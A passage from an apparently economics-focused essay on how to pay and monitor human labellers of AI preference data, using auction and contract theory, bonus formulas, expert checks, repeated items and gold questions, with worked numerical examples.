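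The theory depends on whether, among labellers who look alike to the buyer, those who insist on higher pay do better work. None of these studies quite tests this, because they compare groups that a buyer can already tell apart. A buyer that can see who has a degree can offer those people a different rate. Pay also reflects things other than skill. Students who worked on *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) did so for course credit, and a labeller in Kenya may accept less than an equally good one in the United States because local wages are lower.

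### How much better would they have to be?

It isn't enough for costlier labellers to be slightly better. The table keeps the average value of an hour at $50 and varies how quickly value rises with cost, again with two labellers and one job:

| Extra value per extra $1 of cost | Buyer's gain from an auction | Buyer's gain from a random choice at $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $26.67 | $20 |
| $1 | $23.33 | $20 |
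| $2 | $20.00 | $20 |
| $3 | $16.67 | $20 |
| $4 | $13.33 | $20 |

The auction is better unless each extra dollar of cost brings more than two dollars of value, because virtual cost rises by two dollars for each dollar of cost. If cost is unrelated to quality, a buyer who pays everyone $30 as a precaution loses $6.67 a job. That buyer should let labellers compete on price and use another way to find quality, such as a screening test.

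A few random clickers can still justify a modest price floor. Suppose the cheapest tenth of labellers, who cost less than $12 an hour, click at random and produce worthless work, while an hour's work from anyone else is worth $50. With two bidders, a clicker wins an ordinary auction 19% of the time, and the buyer gains $17.17 on average. The best floor is $20, which cuts the clickers' share of jobs to 15% and raises the buyer's average gain to $18.33. Choosing a labeller at random and paying $30 would cut the clickers' share to 10%, but the buyer would gain only $15 on average.

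## How should pay depend on results when effort is hidden?

Price floors and auctions determine who gets the work, but they can't ensure that person reads both answers. Most labellers can either judge carefully or click at random, and how the job pays may affect which they do.

Suppose judging a comparison carefully costs a labeller $0.30, perhaps a minute of time worth $18 an hour, while guessing costs nothing. The buyer checks one label in ten against an expert's answer. Careful labels pass the check 90% of the time and guesses 50%.

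### The smallest bonus that works

Let $w$ be the base pay for each label and $b$ the bonus for each checked label that passes. This is a linear contract, because pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. It has to meet two constraints:

$$w + 0.09\,b - 0.30 \ge 0$$

$$w + 0.09\,b - 0.30 \ge w + 0.05\,b$$

The top line is the participation constraint, which requires that taking the job and working carefully be at least as good for the labeller as turning it down. The bottom line is the incentive constraint, which requires that working carefully be at least as good as guessing. The 0.09 is the chance that the buyer checks a careful label and it passes, and the 0.05 is the corresponding chance for a guess.

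Base pay appears on both sides of the incentive constraint and cancels out. Raising it from 10 cents to a dollar would attract more labellers but give them no reason to take more care.

This simplifies to $0.04\,b \ge 0.30$, so the bonus must be at least $7.50. That is 25 times the cost of care, because the buyer checks only a tenth of the labels and care raises the chance of passing by only 40 percentage points.

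With this bonus and no base pay, a careful labeller earns $0.675 a label on average and keeps a rent of about $0.38 after the cost of care. The rent is exactly what a guesser would earn. In general, if care costs $c$, the buyer checks a share $q$ of labels, and careful work and guesses pass with probabilities $p_H$ and $p_L$, then

$$b = \frac{c}{q\,(p_H - p_L)} \qquad\qquad \text{rent} = \frac{c\,p_L}{p_H - p_L}$$

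Both rise quickly when careful people often disagree with the checker:

| Careful labels that pass | Smallest bonus per pass | Average pay per label | Rent per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $7.50 | $0.68 | $0.38 |
| 77% | $11.11 | $0.86 | $0.56 |
| 73% | $13.04 | $0.95 | $0.65 |
| 65% | $20.00 | $1.30 | $1.00 |
| 55% | $60.00 | $3.30 | $3.00 |

The 73% row matches how often OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another overall when comparing summaries, and the 65% row matches their agreement on the hardest comparisons. If these figures are typical, the lower half of the table describes preference labelling better than the top row does.

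A buyer will pay for care only if a careful label is worth more than the average pay. At 65% agreement, the buyer won't pay for a careful reading when the label is worth a dollar, even though the reading would cost only 30 cents.

The calculation assumes that the labeller has a fixed batch to finish. If labellers can take as many tasks as they like, someone who guesses every ten seconds earns $135 an hour from the $7.50 bonus, while someone who spends a minute on each label earns $40.50. Changing the bonus doesn't fix this, because both figures change in the same proportion. The buyer has to limit how many labels each person can submit.

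The smallest bonus, $7.50, also stops working if careful labels pass slightly less often than the assumed 90%. At 85%, it rewards care with only 26 cents, and everyone guesses. A $9 bonus would keep labellers careful as long as their pass rate was above about 83%, but it would raise the rent at 90% to $0.51. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) lists this sensitivity to small mistakes as a general weakness of optimal contracts.

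Labellers can also be careful some of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that each further increase in care takes more effort than the last, so going from 95% to 96% is harder than going from 94% to 95%. Suppose a care level of $\eta$ costs the labeller $0.30\eta^2$ dollars a label. The $7.50 bonus then produces a care level of only 0.5. A bonus of $10.50 raises it to 0.7 and a bonus of $13.50 raises it to 0.9, with average pay of $0.82 and $1.16 a label. Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore costs 42% more per label, but makes each label worth 65% more to a buyer who needs more data and faces only random errors.

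### Fines, deposits and luck

The buyer could avoid the rent by fining labellers for failed checks. Paying $3.75 for each pass and charging $3.75 for each fail keeps the gap at $7.50. On average, a careful labeller then earns 30 cents a label, which just covers the cost of care, and a guesser earns nothing. Keeping the original bonus and requiring a deposit of 37.5 cents a label would have the same effect.

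Few labellers would accept either. Dütting and colleagues define limited liability as the requirement that no payment can be negative, and this rule creates the rent. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, point out that minimum wage laws have a similar effect for employees. Most labellers are contractors, but a guaranteed rate has the same effect for them. If the buyer promises 25 cents a label whatever the checks show and pays the bonus on top, the rent rises from $0.38 to $0.63.

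The floor costs the buyer nothing when a labeller needs high pay anyway. Suppose a lawyer will accept the job only for a dollar a label beyond the cost of care. The buyer must pay $1.30 a label on average, which it can offer as a base of 62.5 cents plus a chance at the $7.50 bonus. The lawyer has the same reason to be careful, and the buyer pays no more than it would if it could observe the lawyer's effort. Rent is therefore mainly a problem with labellers who have poor alternatives.

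If labellers didn't mind risk and had no limit on their liability, hidden effort would be easy to deal with. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that the buyer then gains nothing by monitoring. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes the solution as a rental agreement in which the worker pays a fixed fee and keeps whatever the work produces. Taxi drivers can rent cabs on these terms, but labellers have no equivalent because nobody can work out how much one person's labels added to a language model.

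Labellers do mind risk, and incentive pay exposes them to it. If the buyer checks only one label in a batch of 100, the bonus must be $75, and one careful labeller in ten earns nothing for 100 minutes of work. At 65% agreement, the bonus is $200 and about one in three earns nothing. Average pay per label is the same as in the table, but a cautious labeller values uncertain pay at less than its average. The buyer therefore has to offer an even larger bonus or check more often, which the next section covers.

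### Which evidence belongs in the contract?

Someone who dislikes risk would ideally receive a fixed wage, which gives no reason to work. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out how to trade one against the other. For a buyer who doesn't mind risk, the best payment $s(x)$ after result $x$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x)}{f(x)}$$

Here $U'$ is what another dollar is worth to the worker, $f(x)$ is the probability of the result, and $f_a(x)$ is how much that probability changes with a little more effort. $\lambda$ sets the general level of pay, and $\mu$ sets how strongly pay varies with the result. The worker earns more than the general level for results that extra effort makes more likely, and less for results that it makes less likely.

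In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can see the effort, the repairman gets a fixed wage and supplies one unit of effort. If the effort is hidden, his pay has to rise with the machine's running time, which exposes him to risk, and he supplies only half a unit under the best contract. The owner could get more effort from him, but paying him to bear the extra risk would cost more than the extra effort is worth.

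A buyer with the right contract already knows that every labeller was careful, so any failed check is bad luck, even though the formula looks like a way to work out who was lazy. The buyer must still withhold the bonus after a failed check, because labellers who expected forgiveness would stop reading.

Holmström also concluded that basing pay on a further piece of evidence helps if, and only if, it adds information about effort that the existing results don't provide. However noisy the evidence is, adjusting pay slightly in response to it can make both sides better off, provided that collecting it is free. In the repairman's case, it helps to know whether the part that failed was one he looked after.

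For labels, the equivalent is knowing whether an item was clear or contested. Suppose half the checked items are clear and half are contested, and labellers can't tell which are which. Careful labels pass 90% of the time on clear items and 65% of the time on contested ones. If the buyer pays the same bonus for a pass on either kind, the bonus must be $10.91 and the rent is $0.55. If the buyer pays only for passes on clear items, the bonus must be $15, but the rent falls to $0.38.

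Dütting and colleagues' general rule is that, when a worker doesn't mind risk and chooses between two levels of effort, the buyer should pay only for the result that most strongly indicates effort. Care makes a pass 1.8 times as likely on a clear item and 1.3 times as likely on a contested one, so under this rule the buyer would pay a bonus only for passes on clear items. If the labeller dislikes risk, the buyer following Holmström's formula would also pay a smaller bonus on contested items, to spread the risk.

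This works only while labellers can't tell the items apart, and contested items often look contested. A labeller who recognises the contested items, which need judgement, will save effort by guessing on them. The buyer would then get careful labels only where the answer was obvious.

Several things vendors already record, such as time spent on a page or whether the labeller opened a source, might count as informative in Holmström's sense. His result doesn't establish how valuable they are, and a buyer restricted to simple contracts may gain nothing from them. He also assumes that the worker controls only effort, but labellers can leave a page open without reading it. Once pay depends on time per page, a long time becomes weak evidence of reading.

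### When flat pay is better

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs in which workers divide their attention among several tasks and the buyer can measure only some of them. Paying for a measured task makes people do more of it, partly by doing less of the others. One of their examples is paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics expected this to lead teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing. Some teachers may also cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 by giving pupils the test answers.

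Their main result concerns a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all of that work into speed, because only speed earns extra pay. If a job done without attention to detail is worthless, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

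In labelling, the measured task is speed and the unmeasured one is care. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best payment on the measured task becomes simple when the measurement is perfect, as it is for a count of labels:

$$\alpha = B_1 - k\,B_2$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the buyer of another minute spent on output, $B_2$ is the value of another minute spent on care, and $k$ is how much care each minute of output displaces. Suppose another minute of output is worth 10 cents, another minute of care is worth 30 cents, and each minute of output displaces half a minute of care. The best piece rate is then minus 5 cents. But labellers can always slow down without extra effort, so a penalty on output makes little sense, and the buyer should set the rate at zero.

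Three conditions lie behind the case for flat pay:

- The tasks must compete for attention. In labelling they do, because reading takes time.
- The unmeasured task must be essential. Labelling meets this condition better than most jobs, since a label without any reading is a coin flip.
- People must do some of the unmeasured task without a reward. This is the doubtful one. OpenAI's hourly-paid labellers seem to have read the summaries, but OpenAI had also trained and supervised them closely.

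Flat pay can be better value than a bonus if labellers take enough care without one. At $18 an hour and a label a minute, flat pay costs $0.30 a label. With a bonus, fully careful labels cost $0.675 each when careful labellers agree with the checker 90% of the time, and $1.30 when they agree 65% of the time. The information in a label rises with the square of the share of items labelled carefully, so flat pay is better value if labellers would be careful without a bonus on more than 67% of items in the 90% case, or more than 48% in the 65% case. Flat pay is therefore most likely to be better value on the labels that are hardest to check, as long as the errors are random.

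Paying for agreement creates a similar conflict, because a labeller who earns a bonus for matching the checker has a reason to predict the checker's answer instead of giving their own. Suppose 80% of careful people prefer one answer, and the checker is one such person chosen at random. A labeller who prefers the other answer has a 20% chance of matching the checker by saying so and an 80% chance by giving the majority answer. With a $7.50 bonus and one check in ten, hiding the preference raises the labeller's expected pay by 45 cents, which is more than the cost of taking care.

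If half of those in the minority switch to the majority answer, the recorded share rises from 80% to 90%, and the Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores rises from 1.39 to 2.20. Having a single expert check the labels can be worse, because labellers learn that person's tastes. If the expert likes long answers, the bonus leads labellers to favour them too, so their judgements share a bias and are no longer independent.

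The buyer can divide the work instead of weakening the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom find it best to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with weak ones. A developer could pay by results for questions such as whether an answer contains a working recipe for a poison, and by the hour for questions of tone. Different people would have to do the two jobs, because someone doing both would shift attention from the hourly questions to those paid by results.

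Holmström and Milgrom also expect employers to restrict how workers spend their time when results are hard to measure. That would explain why Mercor pays by the hour but monitors its workers' computers. The restriction helps only if workers spend the freed-up time reading. Software that tracks typing adds another measured task, which draws effort away from care, as piece rates do.

### When costs are hidden too

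So far we have assumed that the buyer knows how much careful work costs the labeller. Usually it doesn't, so a labeller can claim a high cost to get a better contract and then not do the work, which economists call a double deviation.

Myerson extended the revelation principle to this case in 1982. As Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, restate it, the buyer loses nothing by using schemes in which labellers report their type, the buyer recommends an action, and honesty followed by obedience is each labeller's best plan. For a labeller of type $\theta$ with recommended action $a_\theta$, the condition is

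$$V(\theta, a_\theta;\, \theta) \ge \max_{a'} V(\theta', a';\, \theta) \quad \text{for every false report } \theta'$$

where $V$ is the labeller's average payoff from a report and an action, given their true type. The maximum on the right covers whatever the labeller might do after lying. With a limited number of types, actions and payments, a computer can find the best scheme by linear programming.

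The two problems can make each other worse. Suppose taking care over a label costs half the labellers $0.30 and the other half $0.60. A careful label is worth $1.50, and a guess is worth nothing. As before, the buyer checks one label in ten, and careful work passes 90% of the time.

| What the buyer can see | Best contract | Buyer's average gain per label |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and care | Pay each labeller their cost | $1.05 |
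| Care only | $0.60 for each careful label | $0.90 |
| Cost only | $7.50 or $15 per pass, depending on cost | $0.49 |
| Neither | $7.50 per pass for everyone | $0.23 |

The buyer loses $0.15 when only costs are hidden and $0.56 when only care is hidden. When both are hidden, it loses about $0.83, more than the sum of the two. In the last row, the labellers with higher costs take the job and guess, because they can't lose money by guessing. A $15 bonus would make everyone careful but leave the buyer with only $0.15. That bonus becomes the better choice once a careful label is worth more than $1.65.

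The buyer can't improve on the last row by offering a choice of contracts. Gottlieb and Moreira prove this for risk-neutral workers with limited liability and a pass-or-fail result, whatever the workers privately know about their costs and ability. If the buyer removes every contract from a menu except the one with the largest bonus, everyone still takes part, because pay can't be negative. Labellers who had a smaller bonus now have more reason to be careful. Each labeller had been choosing the contract that paid them most for their effort, so removing the other options can lower what the buyer pays for that effort but can't raise it.

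Letting suppliers choose between a fixed price and an hourly rate saved money when the buyer could fully check the work. The advice reverses when quality is hard to verify, because anyone planning to guess will choose the hourly rate.

Labelling nearly meets Gottlieb and Moreira's conditions. Checks usually have two outcomes, pay has a floor, and random clicking takes almost no effort. The result can fail if even the least effort means giving something up, for instance because labellers must sit at a monitored computer when they could be earning elsewhere. It also requires that labellers don't mind risk, which is reasonable for many small bonuses but not for a single $200 bonus.

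When workers mind risk, *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels, 2024) shows when the buyer can solve the problems of hidden effort and hidden worker type separately. The method, called decoupling, has three steps, which Chade and Swinkels (2021) set out in an earlier version. The buyer first finds the cheapest pay scheme that would get each type of worker to supply each level of effort. It then treats those costs as known and decides how much effort to ask of each type, much as in Myerson's auction. Finally, it uses the pay schemes from the first step that match those effort levels.

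A worker could take a contract meant for another type and then choose a different level of effort. Decoupling prevents this if the buyer asks so much more of able workers that the last bit of effort is harder for them than for less able workers, despite their ability. It also works if workers have good enough alternatives. But the model has no floor on pay, so it suits lawyers and doctors, whose pay leaves room for a bonus they can lose, better than it suits people labelling for $15 an hour.

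### Choosing which results to aim for

Labellers choose how to direct their effort as well as how much to make. They can be careful on easy items and guess on hard ones, or do just enough to pass. Recent models of "flexible" effort allow for this by assuming that a worker can choose any distribution of results, and that the effort required depends on the distribution chosen.

*Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) gives the full condition for preventing double deviations in this setting. Asking more of people with lower costs is enough in Myerson's auction, but here the buyer must also work out what each labeller would do under a contract meant for someone else.

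If steady results take less effort than erratic ones and workers don't mind risk, the buyer does best to offer a choice of targets, each with a bonus for reaching it. Hidden effort then costs the buyer nothing extra, because a worker who misses the target must have shirked. A single labeller can't guarantee reaching a target, because careful labels sometimes fail checks by chance, but a large vendor nearly can. With an expected pass rate of 90% over 10,000 independent checks, chance typically moves the result by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a vendor that delivers 85% has probably cut corners. Unclear instructions could also cause the shortfall, because they affect every label at once.

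Under different assumptions about costs, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle find that the best menu has two contracts, a flat wage and a pure bonus for the top result. Less productive workers take the wage and produce the lowest result, while the rest take the bonus and reach the top result every time. The finding doesn't apply to preference labels, because labellers can't reach the top result every time.

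Another tool, from Siwen Liu's *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025), is to limit the range of results that a contract rewards. For example, a buyer could stop raising novices' pay at 80% accuracy, so that experts would have little reason to pose as novices. Liu's model has two types of worker, with limited liability and no aversion to risk. It also assumes that workers can control the spread of their results precisely, which labellers can do only roughly. Even under these assumptions, a single unrestricted contract is sometimes best.

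### Competing for work that pays by results

A buyer with several candidates for one job also has to decide whom to hire. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, find the best rule when each candidate privately knows both their cost of effort and their chance of success. Only the ratio of cost to chance of success matters for incentives, because it is the smallest payment for success that makes the effort worthwhile. A candidate whose effort costs 30 cents and who succeeds 90% of the time needs about 33 cents per success, while one whose effort costs 20 cents and who succeeds 70% of the time needs about 29 cents. The rest of the derivation follows Myerson's method, with virtual values that also account for each candidate's chance of success.

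Bollini and colleagues assume that a worker who makes no effort never succeeds. That holds for red-teaming for a prize, where a labeller who does nothing finds no unsafe answers, but not for preference labels, where guesses pass half the time. The bonus must then be at least the cost of effort divided by the improvement in the pass rate over guessing. If every label is checked, the first candidate needs 0.30 / 0.4 = 75 cents and the second needs 0.20 / 0.2 = $1. The first candidate now needs the smaller bonus, so a buyer who ignored guessing would favour the wrong person.

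A vendor may put effort into label quality before it wins a contract, for example by recruiting and training nurses. *Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which bidders invest in quality beforehand and can't recover the investment if they lose. The buyer promises the winner a reward proportional to the quality the buyer later observes. With many similar bidders, the best such reward approaches the full value of the quality to the buyer. In that case, if better labels would be worth an extra $100,000 to a developer, it should promise the vendor nearly all of that amount.

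This is less expensive than it sounds, because competing vendors that expect a reward will offer a lower price to win it, which returns much of the money to the developer. The reward also gives vendors a reason to invest. However, the developer has to observe quality after delivery and pay for it as promised. It could try to measure quality by comparing a reward model trained with the vendor's labels to one trained without them, which is far more practical for a vendor's 100,000 labels than for one labeller's 500.

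## How many labels must be checked for a bonus to work?

Checking more labels makes a bonus depend less on luck, but each check costs the buyer money. The number of checks a buyer needs depends mainly on how much the buyer learns from each one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe any pass-or-fail check with one formula. If $\eta$ is the care level, then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

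A labeller who always guesses passes half the checks, and one who is always careful passes a share $(1+c)/2$, so $c$ measures how well the check separates the two. The careful labeller passes 90% of checks at $c = 0.8$ but only 65% at $c = 0.3$.

Suppose the buyer wants to tell a fully careful labeller from one who guesses on a fifth of the items. The buyer can make two mistakes, failing the first labeller or passing the second. The table shows roughly how many checks keep the chances of these mistakes to 10% in total:

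| Checks a fully careful labeller passes | $c$ | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 2,800 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 200 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 50 |

### Agreement with an expert

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the labeller agrees. Let $p$ be the chance that a careful labeller prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ the chance that the expert does. For that item,

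$$c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If both chances are 95%, $c$ is 0.81, and if both are 80%, it is 0.36. If both are 60%, $c$ is only 0.04, so a fully careful labeller passes 52% of the time, hardly more often than someone guessing. A batch's $c$ is the average over its items. On items where the expert leans one way and careful labellers the other, $c$ is negative, and taking care makes a labeller more likely to fail.

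Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many expert checks per labeller four public datasets would require. The estimate was about 100 to 500 for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, because most of their pairs are close calls. It was far lower for Skywork, which contains mostly clear preferences.

Even 500 checks is optimistic, because the estimates come from a mathematical lower bound that applies to every test, including one that uses the true share of people who prefer each answer. A real expert can offer only an opinion, not that share. Where careful people split 80 to 20, separating the two labellers in the table would take about 530 checks if the buyer knew the majority answer to every item, and about 1,900 if the buyer compared the labels with one expert's.

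The estimates also depend on how evenly people split on each pair, which the researchers had to infer. They used reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback, and human ratings only for HelpSteer.

If a labeller judges 1,000 pairs a week and the buyer assesses them weekly, an expert has to redo several hundred of those pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a buyer who can afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, although somebody would then have to check the experts. Spreading 500 checks over ten weeks would require only 50 a week, but a careless labeller could then supply 10,000 labels before the buyer knew enough to withhold a bonus.

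### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper check, in which the buyer slips some comparisons into the work a second time and counts how often the labeller makes the same choice. Disagreement between labellers doesn't matter for this check, because someone who reads both answers and prefers the concise one should choose it both times.

For this check, $c = 1 - \delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the share of repeats on which careful labellers contradict themselves. If that share is 1%, $c$ is 0.98 and 50 repeats are enough. At 30 cents per careful judgement, those repeats cost $15. The 1,100 checks in the table's second row would cost $1,650 if an expert charged $90 an hour and took a minute per item.

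In the researchers' simulations, showing labellers the same item again often did better than the theoretical limit for expert checks, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has many close calls. That limit assumes the labeller sees each item once, so it doesn't apply to repeats.

However, the researchers assumed values for $\delta$ and didn't measure how consistent careful labellers are. Careful labellers would have to contradict themselves on 27% of repeats before this check became as weak as comparing their answers with those of an expert who agrees with them 73% of the time. That could well happen on close calls, and Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests that many preferences are weak.

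The formula also applies only if a labeller is careful on both showings of an item or on neither. If attention varies independently between showings, the chance of being careful on both is $\eta^2$, which replaces $\eta$ in the formula. Someone with a care level of 0.9 and perfectly stable opinions would then repeat 90.5% of their answers instead of 95%, and the buyer would estimate their care level at 0.81.

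Lazy rules are a worse problem for a consistency bonus. A labeller who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and will outscore a careful one, so the bonus would pay people to introduce the kind of bias that extra labels can't correct. Swapping the order of the two answers when they are shown again catches labellers who always click on the left, but not those who go by length.

Expert checks offer some protection against labellers who follow a length rule, always choosing the longer answer. If the expert prefers the longer answer on 60% of items, these labellers pass 60% of checks, while careful labellers pass 73%. Care then improves the pass rate by 13 points over the length rule, compared with 23 points over guessing. The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile is therefore about three-quarters larger when the alternative is the length rule than when it is guessing.

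### Why labellers stop just above the threshold

Labellers who dislike risk want compensation for uncertain pay, so the buyer falls short of the first-best, the outcome it could reach if it saw the care level directly. More checks make the pay less uncertain. Liu, Wang and colleagues worked out how fast the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks $n$ grows, if labellers can choose any care level from 0 to 1:

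$$\text{bonus contract: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear contract: } \frac{1}{I\,n}$$

These rates describe how quickly the shortfall shrinks as checks are added, not how much money it amounts to. To cut the shortfall to a tenth of its size, a buyer with a linear contract needs ten times as many checks. A buyer with a bonus contract who starts with 100 checks needs more than 50 times as many.

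$I$ is the information in one check, which statisticians call Fisher information. It compares how strongly the pass rate responds to care with how much chance affects the result. The pass rate rises by $c/2$ for each unit of care, and the variance of one check is the pass rate times the fail rate, so

$$I = \frac{(c/2)^2}{\frac{1+c\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1-c\eta}{2}} = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

At a care level of 0.9, $I$ is 1.33 for a check with $c = 0.8$ and 0.097 for one with $c = 0.3$. The weaker check carries about one-fourteenth as much information, so a buyer would need about 1,400 weaker checks to match 100 stronger ones.

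Bonus contracts do worse because labellers adjust their care to the threshold. Suppose a batch has 1,000 labels and a care level of $\eta$ costs the labeller $300\eta^2$ dollars, as in the earlier example of 30 cents a label. The buyer checks 100 labels with $c = 0.8$ and pays $280 if at least 82 pass. A risk-neutral labeller does best with a care level of about 0.9, which gives 86 expected passes and a 9% or so chance of missing the bonus. More care would cost them more than it would add to their expected bonus.

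Now the buyer checks 400 labels and keeps the threshold at 82%. If the labeller stayed at 0.9, they would miss the bonus through bad luck only about 1% of the time. But their score is more predictable, so they need less margin. They ease off to about 0.88 and miss the bonus about 4% of the time, so some of the benefit of better checking goes into saving them effort.

Raising the threshold can backfire. A buyer who wants a care level of 0.9 might set the threshold at 86 passes, the average at that level. With 100 checks and the same $280 bonus, even a fully careful labeller would then earn about $259 on average for work that cost them $300, so they would do better to guess.

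Alternatively, the buyer could pay $13.50 for every percentage point above 67%, which also leads the labeller to choose a care level of 0.9. Average pay is about the same as with the bonus, but it varies less from batch to batch:

| Typical swing in pay per batch | 100 checks | 400 checks |
|---|---|---|
| $280 for passing 82% | $80 | $54 |
| $13.50 for each point above 67% | $47 | $23 |

The extra pay a cautious labeller wants rises roughly with the square of the swing in their pay. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts that extra pay to a quarter under the linear contract, but only to a little under half under the bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than a linear one does.

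If the buyer paid $13.50 for every point from zero instead of from 67%, the labeller would take the same care but earn $1,161 a batch rather than about $257. The buyer can start at 67% because someone guessing will almost never pass that many of 100 checks. With 10 checks, a guesser would pass seven or more 17% of the time. More checks can therefore save money even when labellers don't mind risk, if the buyer can't charge them for bad work.

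A bonus does give the buyer closer control over how careful labellers are, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* points out. In the example, a labeller who finds care 10% easier would raise their care level from 0.9 to 1 under the linear contract, but only to about 0.91 under the bonus. The buyer doesn't know how hard each labeller finds it to be careful, so it may prefer the bonus for its more predictable result.

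### When effort comes in steps

Frick, Iijima and Ishii reached the opposite conclusion about bonuses in *Monitoring with Rich Data* (2023). They assume that a worker chooses from a fixed list of effort levels and can't ease off by a small amount. The shortfall under the best bonus contract then shrinks exponentially as the number of checks $n$ grows, while under a linear contract it still shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$.

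In one of their examples, a worker either works or shirks. If the employer could see the worker's effort, it would pay about 16.1 units for work. If it instead had 20 noisy measurements of effort, then by their formulas a linear contract would cost about 0.65 units more, and the best bonus at most 0.004 units more.

The best threshold in their model is lenient, just above a shirker's average score. Suppose labellers could only judge every item carefully or guess on every item. With 100 checks at $c = 0.8$, the buyer could set the threshold at 60. A careful labeller would practically never fail, and a guesser would get the bonus about 3% of the time.

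The same threshold wastes money if labellers can choose any care level. With the $280 bonus, the labeller in the earlier example would cut their care level to about 0.43 and still receive the bonus about 94% of the time.

Frick and colleagues also find that the threshold should be higher when minimum pay is high enough to leave workers some rent. The chance of passing by luck makes shirking more attractive, so the buyer has to offer more to those who work. The best threshold then gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, and in the example it is about 73 passes out of 100.

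For most labelling, it is more realistic to assume that care varies continuously, since a labeller can always skim one more item. Frick and colleagues note that their exponential result fails under that assumption. Their model is a better fit for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to hand the whole batch to a chatbot.

Their work also helps a buyer choose between checks. Suppose careful workers pass one check 99% of the time and shirkers pass it 20% of the time. For another check, the figures are 80% and 1%. Both checks have a gap of 79 points, but the first is worth about twice as much. Once the buyer has plenty of data, its main loss comes from failing careful workers, so it should look for checks they almost never fail.

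### Gold questions

A gold question with an obvious answer is such a check. If careful labellers answer it correctly 99% of the time, $c$ is 0.98, which is about as good as a repeated item with a very consistent labeller.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two requirements for gold questions. Their answers must be certain, because a buyer can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one when careful people split evenly. The questions must also look like ordinary items, or labellers will save their effort for the questions that affect their pay.

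To find such items cheaply, the researchers scored all the pairs with a reward model and kept those on which it was most certain. They suggest that experts then remove unsuitable pairs. In most of the six datasets tested, the reward model agreed with more than 90% of the recorded labels for the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

This method could build the reward model's biases into the gold questions. If the model scores long answers higher, it may be most certain about pairs in which the better answer is also the longer one, and a labeller who goes by length would pass. The buyer can prevent this by choosing gold questions so that the shorter answer is right in half of them. A labeller who goes by length would then score 50%, the same as guessing. The buyer can't do this with repeated items or ordinary expert checks, because the right answers aren't known when the items are chosen.

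The researchers tested gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were gold questions. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both gold questions right. The researchers told them in the task description that the bonus depended on an attention check.

For half the participants, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select for the bonus, a common device in surveys. The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs:

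| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of gold question picked out better labellers, but the experiment is weak evidence that realistic ones work better. The gap was about four points larger with realistic questions. If ten of the 45 people in a group failed, chance alone would typically move that group's gap by about the same amount. A gap of 11 points is also less than one question out of seven.

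The instructions may also have been a poor test of care. In one published example, the added line told people to select an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although their task was to pick the safer answer. Someone who concentrated on the task and missed the added line would have failed.

Even labellers who failed the realistic questions answered about four in five of the others correctly, so most of them can't have been clicking at random. A buyer who threw out all their work would lose many good labels. A labeller who clicked at random would still get both gold questions right a quarter of the time.

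The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show that paying for correct answers makes anyone more careful. The people who passed may have been just as careful for a flat £1.50. The experiment does show that gold questions can help a buyer find careful labellers.

Five gold questions are enough to catch random clicking, since only 3% of guessers would get all five right. Detecting partial carelessness takes many more. A labeller who guesses on a fifth of the items gets 90% of very easy gold questions right, so has a 59% chance of getting all five. Telling that person from a fully careful one takes about 50 gold questions, in line with the researchers' advice to use a few tens, or up to a hundred.

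### Recognising the gold

Gold questions cost money to prepare, so buyers reuse them, and labellers can exploit this by sharing information. To show how, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, designed a system in which a browser plug-in sends information about each task to a shared server, which works out which parts are probably gold questions. The system still works if the buyer shuffles the questions or generates new ones automatically.

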